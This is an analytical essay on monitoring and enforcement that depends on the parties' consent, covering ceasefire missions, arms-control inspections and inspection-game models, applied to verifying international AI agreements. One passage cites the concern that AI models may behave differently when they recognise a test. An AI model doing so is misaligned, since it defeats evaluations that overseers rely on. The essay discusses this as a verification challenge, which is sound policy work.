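# Monitoring and enforcement when verification depends on the consent of the parties, with lessons for artificial intelligence

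## What a monitor that depends on consent can and cannot do

Parties to an agreement usually bring in monitors, such as observers along a ceasefire line or inspectors at a chemical plant, to check compliance. Most of these monitors can work only where the parties let them in, and few can stop the violations they see. Several groups of researchers now propose monitors for artificial intelligence (AI), and the record of earlier monitors is the best available guide to what these could achieve.

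Kosovo, then part of Yugoslavia, received an unarmed mission and then an armed one within a year. The Kosovo Verification Mission came in 1998 by agreement with the Yugoslav government. Its members were civilian observers from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), an association of European, Central Asian and North American states. If they saw soldiers break the ceasefire, they could record and report it. The Kosovo Force, made up of troops under NATO leadership, came in 1999. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes the force's task as maintaining and enforcing the ceasefire. Its troops could physically intervene in a breach, for example by blocking a road with an armoured vehicle.

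*Monitoring* means observing and reporting what the parties to an agreement do. *Verification* means judging from evidence whether a party is keeping a stated obligation. Either can happen without the other. *Ceasefire monitoring* (Buchanan, Clayton and Ramsbotham, 2021) gives the Philippines as a case of monitoring without verification and Northern Ireland as a case of the reverse. Some papers define verification more broadly. *Ceasefire monitoring* includes investigation and sometimes punishment, while *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) includes monitoring, reporting and judging. The narrow definitions are more useful because a party may well accept being observed but resist being judged.

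*Attribution* is stating publicly which party committed a violation. *Enforcement* is any act, by the monitor or anyone else, that stops a violation or penalizes the violator. (UNIDIR reserves the word for coercion by the UN Security Council, which leaves out much of what states do to one another.) *Intervention capacity* is the monitoring body's own means of stopping a violation in progress, such as the troops in Kosovo. *Backing* is a powerful outsider's readiness to reward compliance or punish violation based on the monitor's findings. A monitor can have either of these without the other. An unarmed inspector has backing if a great power will cut off trade in response to the inspector's report, while a well-armed patrol may have none if no government will act on what it finds. Backing can also consist of *conditional incentives*, which are aid, recognition, legal relief or other benefits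 that continue only while a party complies.

### From access to consequence

A violator faces no consequences until the monitor gets access and detects the violation, somebody attributes it, somebody with the power to respond decides to do so, and the response takes effect. The inspected party can block nearly every one of these steps, though what it needs to do so changes from step to step.

Access is the part of verification that is easiest to block. In 1988 the UN Disarmament Commission agreed on 16 principles of verification. Under one of them, the parties or an organisation conduct verification "with the explicit consent of the parties". Monitors therefore cannot inspect a state that never joins a treaty, and a state that has joined can still limit or delay their access. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows a party that suspects another of cheating to request a challenge inspection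 at short notice. The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team reaches the border. It may then shield sensitive installations and propose another way to demonstrate its compliance. Refusing outright would look like an admission of guilt, but the state has many chances to delay. No challenge inspection had taken place when UNIDIR's handbook appeared, ten years after the convention opened for signature.

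A party that is complying may still resist inspection because inspectors could learn secrets that have nothing to do with compliance. The harm it would suffer as a result is its *exposure cost*. Negotiators can sometimes reduce this harm by limiting what an inspection reveals. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a class of missiles, inspectors could X-ray a missile canister to identify the type of missile inside, but only at a resolution too low to reveal its design.

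States can also monitor each other to some extent without access. *Unilateral intelligence* is information that a state gathers without the other side's permission, mainly by satellite. Its well-known blind spots include underground sites and small-scale work inside large buildings. The monitored state can choose to widen or narrow these blind spots, so its consent still helps. The INF Treaty, for example, required the Soviet Union to open the sliding roofs over its SS-25 missiles at six hours' notice, up to six times a year, so that the United States could see inside by satellite.

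Detection must also come early enough to leave time for a response. Monitors who detect an incident may not have the authority to call it a violation. Ceasefire monitors usually report incidents to an oversight body, which makes that determination. The parties, any of which could be the violator, negotiate whether violators are publicly named. Under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, a joint commission of the United States and the Soviet Union could discuss compliance but had no authority to judge it, and its proceedings stayed secret unless both governments agreed otherwise.

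There are good reasons for such discretion. The safety of ceasefire monitors and their informants often depends on a reputation for neutrality. Buchanan and colleagues also conclude that monitoring is better suited to building confidence than to policing violations, because punishment makes the parties defensive and may drive them out of the agreement. They draw on the experience of about 200 practitioners, officials, researchers and parties to conflicts who met in four workshops. That experience is good evidence of what goes wrong in the field but weaker evidence of how often it happens.

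Others decide whether to respond to what the monitor finds. In a treaty between two states, the joint commission deadlocks if they disagree, and the wronged party must act alone, if necessary by leaving the treaty. In treaties with many members, a case can pass through a series of bodies, from the technical staff up to a conference of all the parties and sometimes the UN Security Council. The Council can impose sanctions or authorise force, and its decisions bind every UN member, but each of its five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto them. In 1993 the United States showed the Council satellite pictures to support its charge that North Korea was breaking its nuclear obligations. The Council took no action in the end, and the two Koreas, Japan and the United States dealt with the matter among themselves.

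Even a firm decision may have little effect. UNIDIR acknowledges that governments ignore many Security Council resolutions, economic sanctions usually work too slowly, and states rarely resort to force. In South Sudan, Buchanan and colleagues report, serious violations of the ceasefire had no meaningful consequences, and monitoring appears to have done little to change the pattern of violence. They argue that a monitor's findings change a party's behavior only if they lead to political, economic or reputational losses greater than the gain from cheating. A monitor that can intervene can sometimes stop a violation itself, without waiting for others to act.

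The power to refuse is therefore very unequal. A weak state can deny inspectors entry, hide a workshop or insist that reports name nobody. It can block the decision to respond only if it or a friendly state has a vote in the body that decides, and others can impose the consequence without its consent. A permanent member of the Security Council can refuse at every step that runs through the UN.

### Consent to enter, to work and to stay

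*Consent* is a party's permission for the monitor to enter, to do particular tasks and to stay. A party gives these three permissions on separate occasions, and granting one does little to guarantee that it will grant the others.

Consent to entry can be partial from the start. UN Peacekeeping's *Principles of peacekeeping* makes the consent of the main parties a condition of any mission. It also warns that a leader's signature does not guarantee the agreement of local commanders, and even less that of armed groups that did not sign. Outsiders sometimes make the problem worse by pressing for an agreement the fighters do not want. Buchanan and colleagues think that monitoring in those conditions can reduce the parties' confidence in the peace process.

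A party can accept a monitor and still make it nearly useless by disputing the terms of its mandate, including where it may go, what counts as a violation and who will hear about it. But a party can also restrict its consent in good faith. Under the INF Treaty, each side could strike names off the other's list of inspectors. A short-notice inspection team had at most ten members and normally one day on the site, always with an escort, and the inspected side took all the measurements. Yet the treaty provided for more detailed verification than any earlier nuclear arms treaty. The restrictions did little to weaken verification because the two governments had also agreed, in equal detail, on what the inspectors were entitled to see.

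Drafters find consent to stay the hardest kind of consent to provide for. The parties may lose interest while monitors are being deployed, and a host may later withdraw its permission. Watson, Street and Hartmann (2025), in *Stick or Twist*, note that host countries have asked several UN peacekeeping missions to leave in recent years, and ISS Africa's *UN peace operations review may struggle to deliver for Africa*, from September 2026, reports reduced support from host nations and a chronic shortage of money. A monitor that the host can send home has a motive to write mild reports. But UN Peacekeeping warns that a mission that goes easy on violations for fear of retaliation may lose its credibility, and with it the consent it was trying to protect.

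### Force and the UN Charter

UN law draws a distinction that roughly matches the two missions in Kosovo. Chapter VI of the UN Charter covers the peaceful settlement of disputes, and lawyers traditionally associate it with missions that the parties have accepted. Chapter VII covers threats to the peace, breaches of the peace and acts of aggression, and allows the Security Council to authorise armed force against a state's will. The UN's *General Guidelines for Peace-keeping Operations* similarly distinguishes peacekeeping, which implements or monitors what the conflicting parties have agreed and has their consent, from enforcement, which is for cases where all other efforts have failed.

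According to UN Peacekeeping, the Security Council has never invoked Chapter VI, and it now often invokes Chapter VII for missions in unstable countries whose governments have agreed to them, partly as a show of resolve. The chapter number in a resolution is therefore a poor guide to whether a mission has consent. A better test is whether the mission could lawfully continue without the main parties' consent. What the UN calls robust peacekeeping could not. Its troops may use force locally, for instance to protect civilians, but the host state or the main parties have agreed to their presence. Peace enforcement needs no such agreement, but it is rare. Watson and colleagues find that the UN has never sent out a mission under its own command with enforcement as its sole task. They argue that it should not start, because such operations have harmed civilians and because taking a side means losing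 impartiality.

Monitoring arrangements range from wholly voluntary to imposed. At the voluntary end, an AI company invites an outside evaluator to test a model, chooses what the evaluator may see, and can cancel the test. An observer mission such as the OSCE's in Ukraine needs all the organisation's member states, including Russia, to agree before it can begin or continue. A state consents to treaty inspections when it joins the treaty, and afterwards it normally has no right to refuse a visit that the treaty's governing body has approved. At the imposed end, the Security Council created the UN Special Commission after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War to verify the destruction of Iraq's most dangerous weapons, and gave it the right to enter any site. Even the Special Commission needed some practical cooperation from Iraq, and its work suffered badly when Iraq withheld it.

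### What there would be to monitor in AI

A *training run* is the computation that produces or improves an AI model. *Compute* is the computing work used to train or run a model, mostly on specialised chips, and engineers count it in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Governments that agreed to restrain AI might want to know whether a rival had carried out a very large training run, where its chips were, and which models its companies and agencies had put to use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concentrates on the first two and on authenticating tests of finished models. The European Union's AI Act already presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that no regulator has an independent technical way to check the figure a developer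 reports.

Most proposals would monitor compute, because the other ingredients of AI, data and algorithms, are easy to copy and hide. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* points out that advanced AI requires compute, that large clusters of chips are conspicuous, and that inspectors can count chips and governments can withhold them. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced chips. But *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites work by the research group Epoch AI that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner, but identified the buildings that house only 15% of them. Epoch AI was looking only for large sites, so a determined search would find more. Koopmanschap and Barten still expect hidden chips to become the weakest point of any agreement, because the less compute a violation requires,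 the more ordinary buildings could conceal it.

A monitor's warnings also become less useful as a pause goes on. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development during which the supply of compute keeps growing. The longer the pause has lasted, the sooner a secret project can reach the frontier at which everyone else stopped, and the less time the others have to respond once they detect it. Finished models are also difficult to verify in ways that have no close parallel in missiles. They are opaque, developers update them quickly, and, as Dong observes in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, they may behave differently when they recognise a test.

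The parties are also harder to identify in AI than in arms control, because companies build most of the models but only states can make treaties. One draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would make each state responsible for everyone in its jurisdiction. The state would promise not to conduct or permit training runs above a set limit, and to report smaller but still substantial runs before they begin. Companies would then admit inspectors because their own governments required it. But the two governments that matter most, the American and the Chinese, are not yet able to require much. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (mid-2026) describes the American government's process for evaluating models as voluntary and incomplete, and finds that China has no evaluator with clear authority.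 The think tank IFP wants the two countries to use their dialogue on AI to prepare verification measures. Under any resulting agreement, both would be subject to inspection, and both have a veto in the Security Council.

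## Theory: when detection deters cheating, and when penalties drive parties away

A government that can veto the UN's response to its own violation may still lose something by cheating, and whether it cheats will depend largely on how much it expects to lose. In January 1961, governments were negotiating a ban on nuclear tests, and most of the argument was about how to detect secret ones. That month Fred Iklé, a RAND Corporation strategist who later headed the American arms control agency, pointed out in an article titled "After Detection—What?" that detection will not deter a state that thinks it can prevent the reaction or live with it.

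*The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé, 1960), a study for RAND, considers four kinds of consequence: the effect on world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military measures that restore the situation as it would have been without the agreement, and measures that go further. Iklé was pessimistic about most of them. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, recounts that Iklé expected little of world opinion, because people forget quickly, and thought sanctions would worry cautious violators more than adventurous ones. The injured government might also hold back, because other long-term policies would matter more to it than punishing an evasion that had already succeeded.

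### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that a party would gain g = 10 by cheating, that the monitor detects cheating with probability p = 0.8, and that detection brings a penalty L. If the monitor can only report cheating, the cheater keeps its gain even when caught. The penalty deters cheating if its expected value, pL, is at least g, so L must be at least 12.5.

If the monitor, or somebody acting on its alarm, can stop a violation before the cheater gains from it, the cheater keeps the 10 only when the monitor misses the violation, which happens one time in five. The expected gain falls to (1 − p)g = 2. The condition becomes pL ≥ (1 − p)g, so a penalty of 2.5 is enough to deter cheating. Being able to intervene helps most when detection is already good. With p at 0.5, it would only halve the required penalty, from 20 to 10, because half of all violations would still succeed.

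So far the monitor could come without the party's consent. If consent is necessary, an honest party will join only if the benefit of the agreement, B = 6, is at least as large as the harm from exposure, E = 3, plus the expected penalty for something it did not do. If the monitor raises a false alarm with probability f = 0.3, and the party then receives the full penalty, L, this condition is B ≥ E + fL, so the penalty can be at most 10.

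No penalty now works for the monitor that can only report. If L is 10, the party joins, but cheating still brings it an average net gain of 2. If L is 12.5, the party stays out. For a monitor that can intervene, any penalty from 2.5 to 10 deters cheating and leaves the party willing to join. But a monitor that can stop a violation usually needs closer access to the party's secrets than one that can only report. If the power to intervene raises E to 5.5, the party will accept a penalty of at most 1.67, which is less than the 2.5 needed to deter cheating.

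| Monitor | Smallest penalty that deters | Largest penalty the party accepts | Penalties that do both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports only, E = 3 | 12.5 | 10 | none |
| Can intervene, E = 3 | 2.5 | 10 | 2.5 to 10 |
| Can intervene, E = 5.5 | 2.5 | 1.67 | none |

In general, a workable penalty exists for a reporting-only monitor if g/p ≤ (B − E)/f, and for a monitor that can intervene if (1 − p)g/p ≤ (B − E)/f. False alarms matter at least as much as missed violations. Perfect detection would lower the reporting-only monitor's required penalty to 10, which the party would only just accept. Halving the false-alarm probability to 0.15 would raise the highest penalty the party would accept to 20, well above the required penalty.

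The example overstates how well the monitor deters cheating because it ignores the risk that an honest party faces a false alarm. Cheating raises a party's chance of being penalized only from 0.3 to 0.8. With that correction, the smallest penalties that deter cheating rise from 12.5 and 2.5 to 20 and 4. The reporting-only monitor still fails, and the other still succeeds until the exposure cost rises.

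Lippitz and Strait (1989), in *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections*, worked out a condition of this kind at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. They studied short-notice visits to places where satellites or other intelligence had detected something suspicious. In their model, the inspector responds when the evidence crosses a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more violations but accuses more honest parties, so the inspector can improve on both counts only with a better detection system.

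A visit can clear up a false suspicion, which lowers f, but its effect on p is less certain. Suppose a satellite photographs a forbidden missile, and the other side moves the missile before the inspectors arrive. If the inspectors find an empty shed, the accusing government will have trouble justifying any response, and it may be worse off than if it had relied on the photograph. Lippitz and Strait expected the Soviet Union to do all it could to keep inspectors from finding a violation. They still thought visits could deter cheating, because a cheater who expects them must scatter its factories and pay for concealment, and so gains less from cheating even if it is never caught. They leave exposure cost out of their formal condition, though they mention the loss of sensitive information as a drawback of inspection.

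Two political scientists, Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, consider exposure cost the main reason arms control fails. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), an analysis of a possible race to build artificial superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), sets out their argument. Monitoring has to reveal enough for the other side to trust that a state is complying, but not so much that it endangers the state's security, because the state may then prefer an arms race. In the terms of the example, a monitor usually raises p by looking harder, which also raises E, and for some weapons no level of monitoring satisfies both sides.

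How bad the conflict is depends on the technology. Vaynman and Volpe argue that the harder it is to tell military from civilian use, the more an inspector must see. *The Manhattan Trap* draws on their work and infers that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed. It argues that an agreement confined to superintelligence has better prospects because a race to build it would be self-defeating, so states would gain enough from an agreement to tolerate imperfect inspections. This amounts to a claim that B is very large, which a government that expected to win the race would not accept.

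### Where the penalty comes from when there is no enforcer

When one party to an agreement between equals cheats, the other's most readily available penalty is to end its own restraint, because it needs nobody's permission to do so. For example, if one state builds forbidden missiles, the other can build them too.

Iklé called such measures restorative and doubted that they would deter much. Roberts quotes his summary of the cheater's view, "heads you lose, tails we're even". A cheater wins if it goes undetected, and if caught is only back where it would have been without an agreement. Iklé had more faith in punitive measures that would leave the cheater worse off than if there had been no agreement, such as a military build-up larger than the violation itself required. But the injured country would then have to make what he called a double sacrifice, paying for the build-up and accepting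 the risks of a fiercer arms race.

There is a gap in the argument about being even. A party deciding whether to cheat already has an agreement, so it should compare the consequences of cheating with the agreement's continuing, and a party that values the agreement has something to lose. Game theorists capture this by letting the parties play the same game again and again. Suppose that each year of mutual restraint is worth b to a party, after subtracting exposure cost, and that the party gives each year's benefits a weight δ, between 0 and 1, relative to those of the year before. If the other side responds to a detected violation by ending its restraint for good, the penalty is the value of all the lost future years, L = δb/(1 − δ). Putting this into pL ≥ g gives the repeated-game condition:

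pδb/(1 − δ) ≥ g

Suppose b is 3 a year (6 minus 3), with g still 10 and p still 0.8. Without false alarms, the threat of withdrawal deters cheating if δ is at least about 0.81. A government that gives next year's benefits 90% of the weight of this year's will therefore comply, but one that expects to lose office soon and cares little about what comes after probably will not.

With false alarms, patience may not be enough to deter cheating. If there is a 0.3 chance each year that a mistaken accusation will end the agreement, it will last a little over three years on average even if everyone is honest. Its future value then can't exceed 10, which is too little to deter cheating however patient the parties are. If they responded to an alarm with a temporary suspension instead of permanent withdrawal, honest agreements would survive more mistakes, but the shorter the suspension, the smaller the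 penalty for a real cheater.

Reciprocal withdrawal also fails if cheating once brings a decisive advantage. The formula assumes that the injured party can still take something away afterwards. If the violation has destroyed the injured party's army or put the cheater permanently ahead, L is close to zero no matter how much both sides valued the agreement. In Gan's model of an AI pause, for example, a breakout discovered too late is final, and the other government can no longer punish it.

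Deterrence also weakens as detection slows, because the cheater gains for longer and the penalty comes later. Suppose that discovery is certain and that δ is 0.9. If discovery takes two years, the cheater gains 19 in present value and loses 24.3, so cheating is not worthwhile. If it takes three, the cheater gains 27.1 and loses only 21.9. A monitor that finds every violation can therefore fail to deter cheating if detection takes a year too long.

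A known end date also undermines compliance. *Reputation and Repeated Games*, a chapter of Eric Rasmusen's game theory textbook, considers a chain store that faces possible competitors in 20 markets. The store's reason to fight a newcomer is to frighten off later ones. In the last market there is nobody left to frighten, so the store has no reason to fight. Everyone can foresee this, so fighting in the 19th market would be pointless too, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first. Similarly, an agreement with a fixed final year gives nobody a reason to comply in that year, which weakens the threat that sustained compliance in earlier years. Real parties are seldom so sure when a relationship will end, and that uncertainty helps sustain compliance.

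Even in a treaty with many members, a violation that endangers only a few of them may not bring together a coalition to punish it. Roberts observes that states in the Middle East took little interest in North Korea's breach of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that East Asian states took little interest in Iraq's. A distant member would also have little reason to respond by withdrawing its own restraint, since that would mostly alarm its neighbors. Roberts adds that some allies of the United States had come to doubt American evidence of violations, though he suspects that disputing the evidence was often more convenient than acting on it.

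### The inspection game

All the calculations above treat the probability of detection as a fixed number, unaffected by what the parties do. Tsebelis (1989) objected to this assumption in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, calling it the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who acts as if he were alone on his island until he finds a footprint. A driver deciding whether to speed is playing a game against police who have their own interests and may well patrol less once drivers slow down.

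Tsebelis assumed that drivers prefer to speed when no police are around and to obey the limit otherwise, and that the police prefer to enforce the law only when drivers break it, because enforcement takes effort. No fixed pair of choices is stable under these assumptions. If the police always patrol, drivers slow down, the police stop patrolling, drivers speed up again and the police return. In the only equilibrium, both sides choose at random, each with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between its two options.

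*Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) uses a version of the game that is easy to calculate. A violator gains g but loses L if inspected. The inspector spends k on each inspection and earns r for each violation it catches. Inspecting is worthwhile only if the frequency of violations is at least k/r, and violating is worthwhile only if the frequency of inspections is at most g/L. In equilibrium, violations occur with frequency k/r and inspections with frequency g/L.

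Suppose that g = 10, k = 1 and r = 5. With a penalty of 20, the inspector inspects half the time and the other side violates 20% of the time. If the penalty doubles to 40, inspections fall to 25%, which saves the inspector money, but violations stay at 20%. Rewards for good behavior have the same effect in Tsebelis's model, so conditional incentives would be no better than punishment. To reduce violations, one has to change the inspector's payoffs by making inspections cheaper or successful catches more valuable.

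Tsebelis applied the argument to economic sanctions between countries. If a sanction would cost the target more than it gains by misbehaving, the sanction's size has no effect on how often the target misbehaves. If it would cost less, the target always misbehaves. He also argued that the result does not depend on perfect rationality, since drivers and police who gradually shift towards whatever has worked better lately would end up at the same frequencies. The only empirical support he could cite was a 1978 review that found no good evidence either way on whether penalties deter crime, which is weak support for a theory that predicts no deterrence.

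Critics soon challenged the set-up. In Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis (1990), *Crime and Punishment*, Bianco called for a repeated game and Ordeshook for more than two players, while Tsebelis defended his original analysis. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992), in *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?*, showed that the result fails if the policy-maker moves first, and that if both sides move at once, it holds only when the available policies are discrete and the change in payoffs is small enough. Pradiptyo (2007), in *Does Punishment Matter?*, revised the payoffs using empirical studies of crime and concluded that the severity of punishment may matter after all.

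Moving first matters because it lets the inspector commit to a strategy. In the numerical example, an inspector with a penalty of 20 could announce that it will inspect slightly more than half the time, whatever happens. A party would then do worse by violating than by complying, so violations would stop. Tsebelis was right that the police would then be tempted to cut their patrols, so the deterrent works only if they cannot. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, use the term "leader" for an inspector that announces a strategy and sticks to it, and regard leadership as a natural feature of inspection. A treaty can supply the commitment by fixing the number of inspections in advance and giving the inspectorate a budget that it must spend on them.

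*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) shows the limits of such a quota. In its model, an inspector has a fixed number of inspections to spread over a larger number of periods, and the inspected party can count them. Following earlier work by Michael Maschler, von Stengel finds that a party facing an inspector that has committed to a strategy behaves legally as long as any inspections remain. With one inspection, two periods and a penalty equal to the gain from cheating, the inspector should inspect in the first period with probability one third and otherwise save the inspection for the second. The party then complies in the first period, but it can cheat safely in the second if the inspection has already been used. An inspectorate that must sometimes announce that it has run out of inspections therefore gives the party valuable information.

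Another criticism concerns the assumption that the violator's penalty does not affect the inspector's reward. *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?* (Chiarini and Marzano 2016) examines tax evasion, where the revenue agency collects the fine. If an audit costs c, the tax due is T and the fine is d times the tax, the equilibrium rate of evasion is c/(T(1 + d)). A higher fine makes audits more profitable, so evasion falls. This seems right for tax collectors, but most treaty monitors collect no fines. If the host can expel the monitor, a heavier penalty may even make an honest report more dangerous to the monitor's future. The monitor's reward r would then fall as the penalty L rises, and since the frequency of violations is k/r, heavier penalties could make violations more common.

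Ishikawa and Fontanari find a different reason why penalties can still deter crime. They simulate limited numbers of citizens and inspectors who copy whoever is doing better, until chance eventually eliminates one strategy in each group. Crime is likely to be the strategy eliminated when penalties are high and, more surprisingly, when they are only slightly larger than the gain from crime. Intermediate penalties work worst. When inspectors are extremely scarce, the size of the penalty stops mattering, and the outcome depends on how common crime was at the start. These results are hard to apply to a treaty among a few governments, each of which plans its own policy and has few others to copy. For treaties, the more useful result of the whole debate is that penalties deter reliably only if something other than the latest violation rate makes the inspector keep inspecting.

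### Management or enforcement

The analysis so far assumes that parties break their promises because they expect to gain. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, in *On Compliance* (1993), argued that this is the wrong assumption for most treaties. In their view, states work hard to negotiate agreements that suit their interests, and once they have signed, their bureaucracies and their sense of obligation incline them to comply. When they fail to, the usual reasons are ambiguous treaty language, a lack of money or administrative capacity, or the time it takes to change an economy. Chayes and Chayes recommended managing these problems by clarifying the rules, settling disputes, publishing information and giving technical help. They argued that sanctions are costly to organise, rarely seem legitimate to those who suffer them, and mostly fail to address the causes of non-compliance.

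Downs, Rocke and Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They accepted that compliance is generally high and that enforcement plays little part in it, but argued that this is because states mostly sign treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway. They call a treaty *deep* to the extent that it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Deeper cooperation brings larger benefits but also a larger temptation to cheat, so sustaining it requires heavier punishment. High compliance with shallow treaties is therefore very little evidence that management would be enough for a deep one.

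Both positions are consistent with the worked example. In a shallow agreement, the gain from cheating, g, is small. If g is 2 instead of 10, a penalty of 2.5 is enough with a monitor that only reports, the same penalty that was enough with the intervening monitor when g was 10. Embarrassment alone might be enough. But a party that breaks a rule through confusion or incapacity gains nothing from the breach, and a heavier penalty cannot deter a breach it did not intend. The penalty harms that party as a false alarm would. If many breaches are of this kind, harsh enforcement will mostly drive honest members away, as the Chayeses feared.

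Compliance rates alone cannot settle the dispute, because states choose which agreements to make and have some idea in advance which they will keep. But the two sides disagree less about deep agreements between rivals than about treaties in general. The case for relying on management alone looks weak where a successful violation would bring a large military advantage. Management still helps there, because a joint commission that clears up misunderstandings lowers f, which makes a serious penalty easier to accept.

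### Guarantors, and what consent reveals

Reciprocal withdrawal works only if each side keeps the means to withdraw. Walter (1997), in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, argues that this condition separates wars between states from civil wars. After a peace treaty, two states keep their armies and return behind their borders, so if one cheats, the other can fight again from roughly the position it held before. After a civil war, a settlement that reunites the country requires at least one side, and usually both, to disband its forces. A rebel army that complies therefore gives up its only means of punishing the government for cheating.

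Enemies in civil wars often do reach terms, which Walter takes as evidence that the obstacle is disarming safely rather than bargaining. Of 41 civil wars between 1940 and 1990, 17 had formal peace negotiations, and nearly all of those produced at least a draft ceasefire. Disarming gradually does not remove the problem, because at some point one side becomes too weak to defend itself, and its opponent can wait until then to attack. People might reject even a plan that was 95% safe if they expected to be annihilated should it fail.

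An outside power can supply the missing penalty by promising to protect whichever side the other attacks. Walter sets three conditions for believing such a promise. The guarantor needs its own reason to keep the promise, such as an alliance, an investment or an old colonial tie. It must have enough force to punish either side and be willing to use it. And it should show its resolve in advance, for example by stationing troops where any attack would involve them, as Britain did in Zimbabwe. Most unarmed monitors meet none of these conditions, so a party that is about to disarm has good reason to ask who would back them with force. Walter concedes that a guarantee can do little when combatants would rather keep fighting than accept any possible settlement.

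Even when a monitor has no force, each side may still learn something about the other from its consent to being monitored. Fortna and Martin (2009) developed this idea for peacekeeping in civil wars, and Yuen explains their model in *Negotiating Peacekeeping Consent*. Peacekeepers are a burden to the parties, who may have to admit patrols, withdraw troops or give up territory. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that a sincere party gains 6 from lasting peace, while an insincere one gains only 4 from a pause in which to regroup. If the burden of the mission is 5 for each, the sincere party accepts it and the insincere one refuses, so each party's decision reveals whether it is sincere. Game theorists call this a separating equilibrium.

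The signal works only within a limited range of costs. At a cost of 3 both parties would accept the mission, and at 7 both would refuse, so their choice would reveal nothing. In between there can also be mixed cases, in which some insincere parties accept the mission as a bluff. They may do so because an opponent who would never trust a ceasefire alone may agree to one with peacekeepers, which would give the bluffer the pause it wants.

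Exposure cost can help distinguish honest parties from those that plan to cheat, even though a lower E was always better in the worked example because it made room for a larger penalty. If monitoring places no burden on the parties, those that plan to cheat will welcome it too, so their consent doesn't signal honesty. Ideally the burden would fall more heavily on cheaters, as a penalty after accurate detection does, but a loss of trade secrets harms honest and dishonest parties alike. Yuen adds that the parties bargain over the terms of their consent and can reduce the exposure cost before they agree to it, which weakens the signal.

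### Mediators without power, and expected intervention

*Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) is more encouraging about outsiders who cannot enforce anything. In its model, two rivals are dividing a prize, and each knows its own military strength but not the other's. War can break out because a strong party demands more than its opponent believes it deserves, or because a weak one pretends to be strong. A mediator hears from each side in private and recommends a division, which either may reject in favor of war. When conflict is intense or uncertainty is large, the mediator makes war less likely than the rivals could by talking directly. In this model, an arbitrator who could impose a settlement would do no better.

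The mediator succeeds by withholding some of what it knows. If it always told a strong party that its opponent was weak, the strong party would exploit this, and weak parties would stop admitting their weakness. Keeping its recommendations somewhat vague makes honesty safer. This supports the discretion many monitors practice, at least for information about strength. It does not show that a monitor can do without enforcement, because the model ends once both sides accept a division. It therefore leaves out the problem Iklé raised, that a party may accept the terms and then secretly break them.

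If outsiders do have power, the parties will prepare for its use. *Third Party Intervention and Strategic Militarization* (Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues, 2019) studies how the expectation of intervention changes what the parties do before any crisis begins. A challenger, such as a rebel group, decides in secret whether to arm. The government then makes a single offer without knowing whether the challenger is armed, and if the challenger refuses, they fight. A generous offer satisfies even an armed challenger. A low offer concedes less if the challenger is unarmed but leads to war if it is armed. In equilibrium the challenger sometimes arms and the government sometimes risks the low offer.

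Outsiders who limit the damage of war can make war more likely, as another invented example shows. Suppose an armed challenger has a 45% chance of winning a war that leaves 60% of the prize intact, and an unarmed challenger has a 20% chance of winning a war that leaves 80% intact. Arming costs 5% of the prize. By the formulas of Meirowitz and colleagues, the challenger arms 22% of the time, and the chance of war is 9.8%. If both sides expect relief and reconstruction to save a further tenth of the prize in either kind of war, the challenger arms 31% of the time, and the chance of war rises to 11.5%.

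In the same model, raising the price of weapons, for example with an embargo, makes war more likely unless the price rises enough to deter arming altogether. If arming costs 10% of the prize instead of 5%, the challenger arms just as often, but the government gambles on the low offer twice as often, and the chance of war doubles to nearly 20%. Once the cost passes 11%, arming is no longer worthwhile, the government knows this, and the risk of war drops to zero.

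These results depend on a simple bargaining model in which the government makes one final offer and cannot see whether the challenger has armed. Meirowitz and colleagues also treat outside help as a change in the payoffs, without asking whether the outsider would want to provide it when the time came. But the general warning seems sound. In the worked example, g was fixed, and a monitor's capacity to intervene only reduced what a cheater could keep. If the parties expect outsiders to limit their losses whatever they do, g may rise before the monitor arrives. Aid that depends on a party's own conduct is less likely to have this effect, if someone can observe the conduct and is willing to stop the aid.

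## Statistical studies of ceasefires and peacekeeping missions

If monitors who can only report deter little, ceasefires should break down more often under unarmed observers than under armed troops. If consent is a sign of sincerity, ceasefires should last longer where the parties welcomed monitors. Political scientists have tested both predictions on the wars since 1945 by comparing ceasefires that outsiders monitored with ceasefires that they did not. The results do not clearly support either prediction, partly because there have been so few missions to compare.

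### Hazard ratios and the selection problem

Simply counting how many wars resumed with peacekeepers present and how many without ignores how long each peace lasted. In Rwanda, one peace ended in 1990 after 26 years and another ended in 1994 after less than a year, yet both would count as the same kind of failure. There is also no good way to count a peace that is still holding when the data end.

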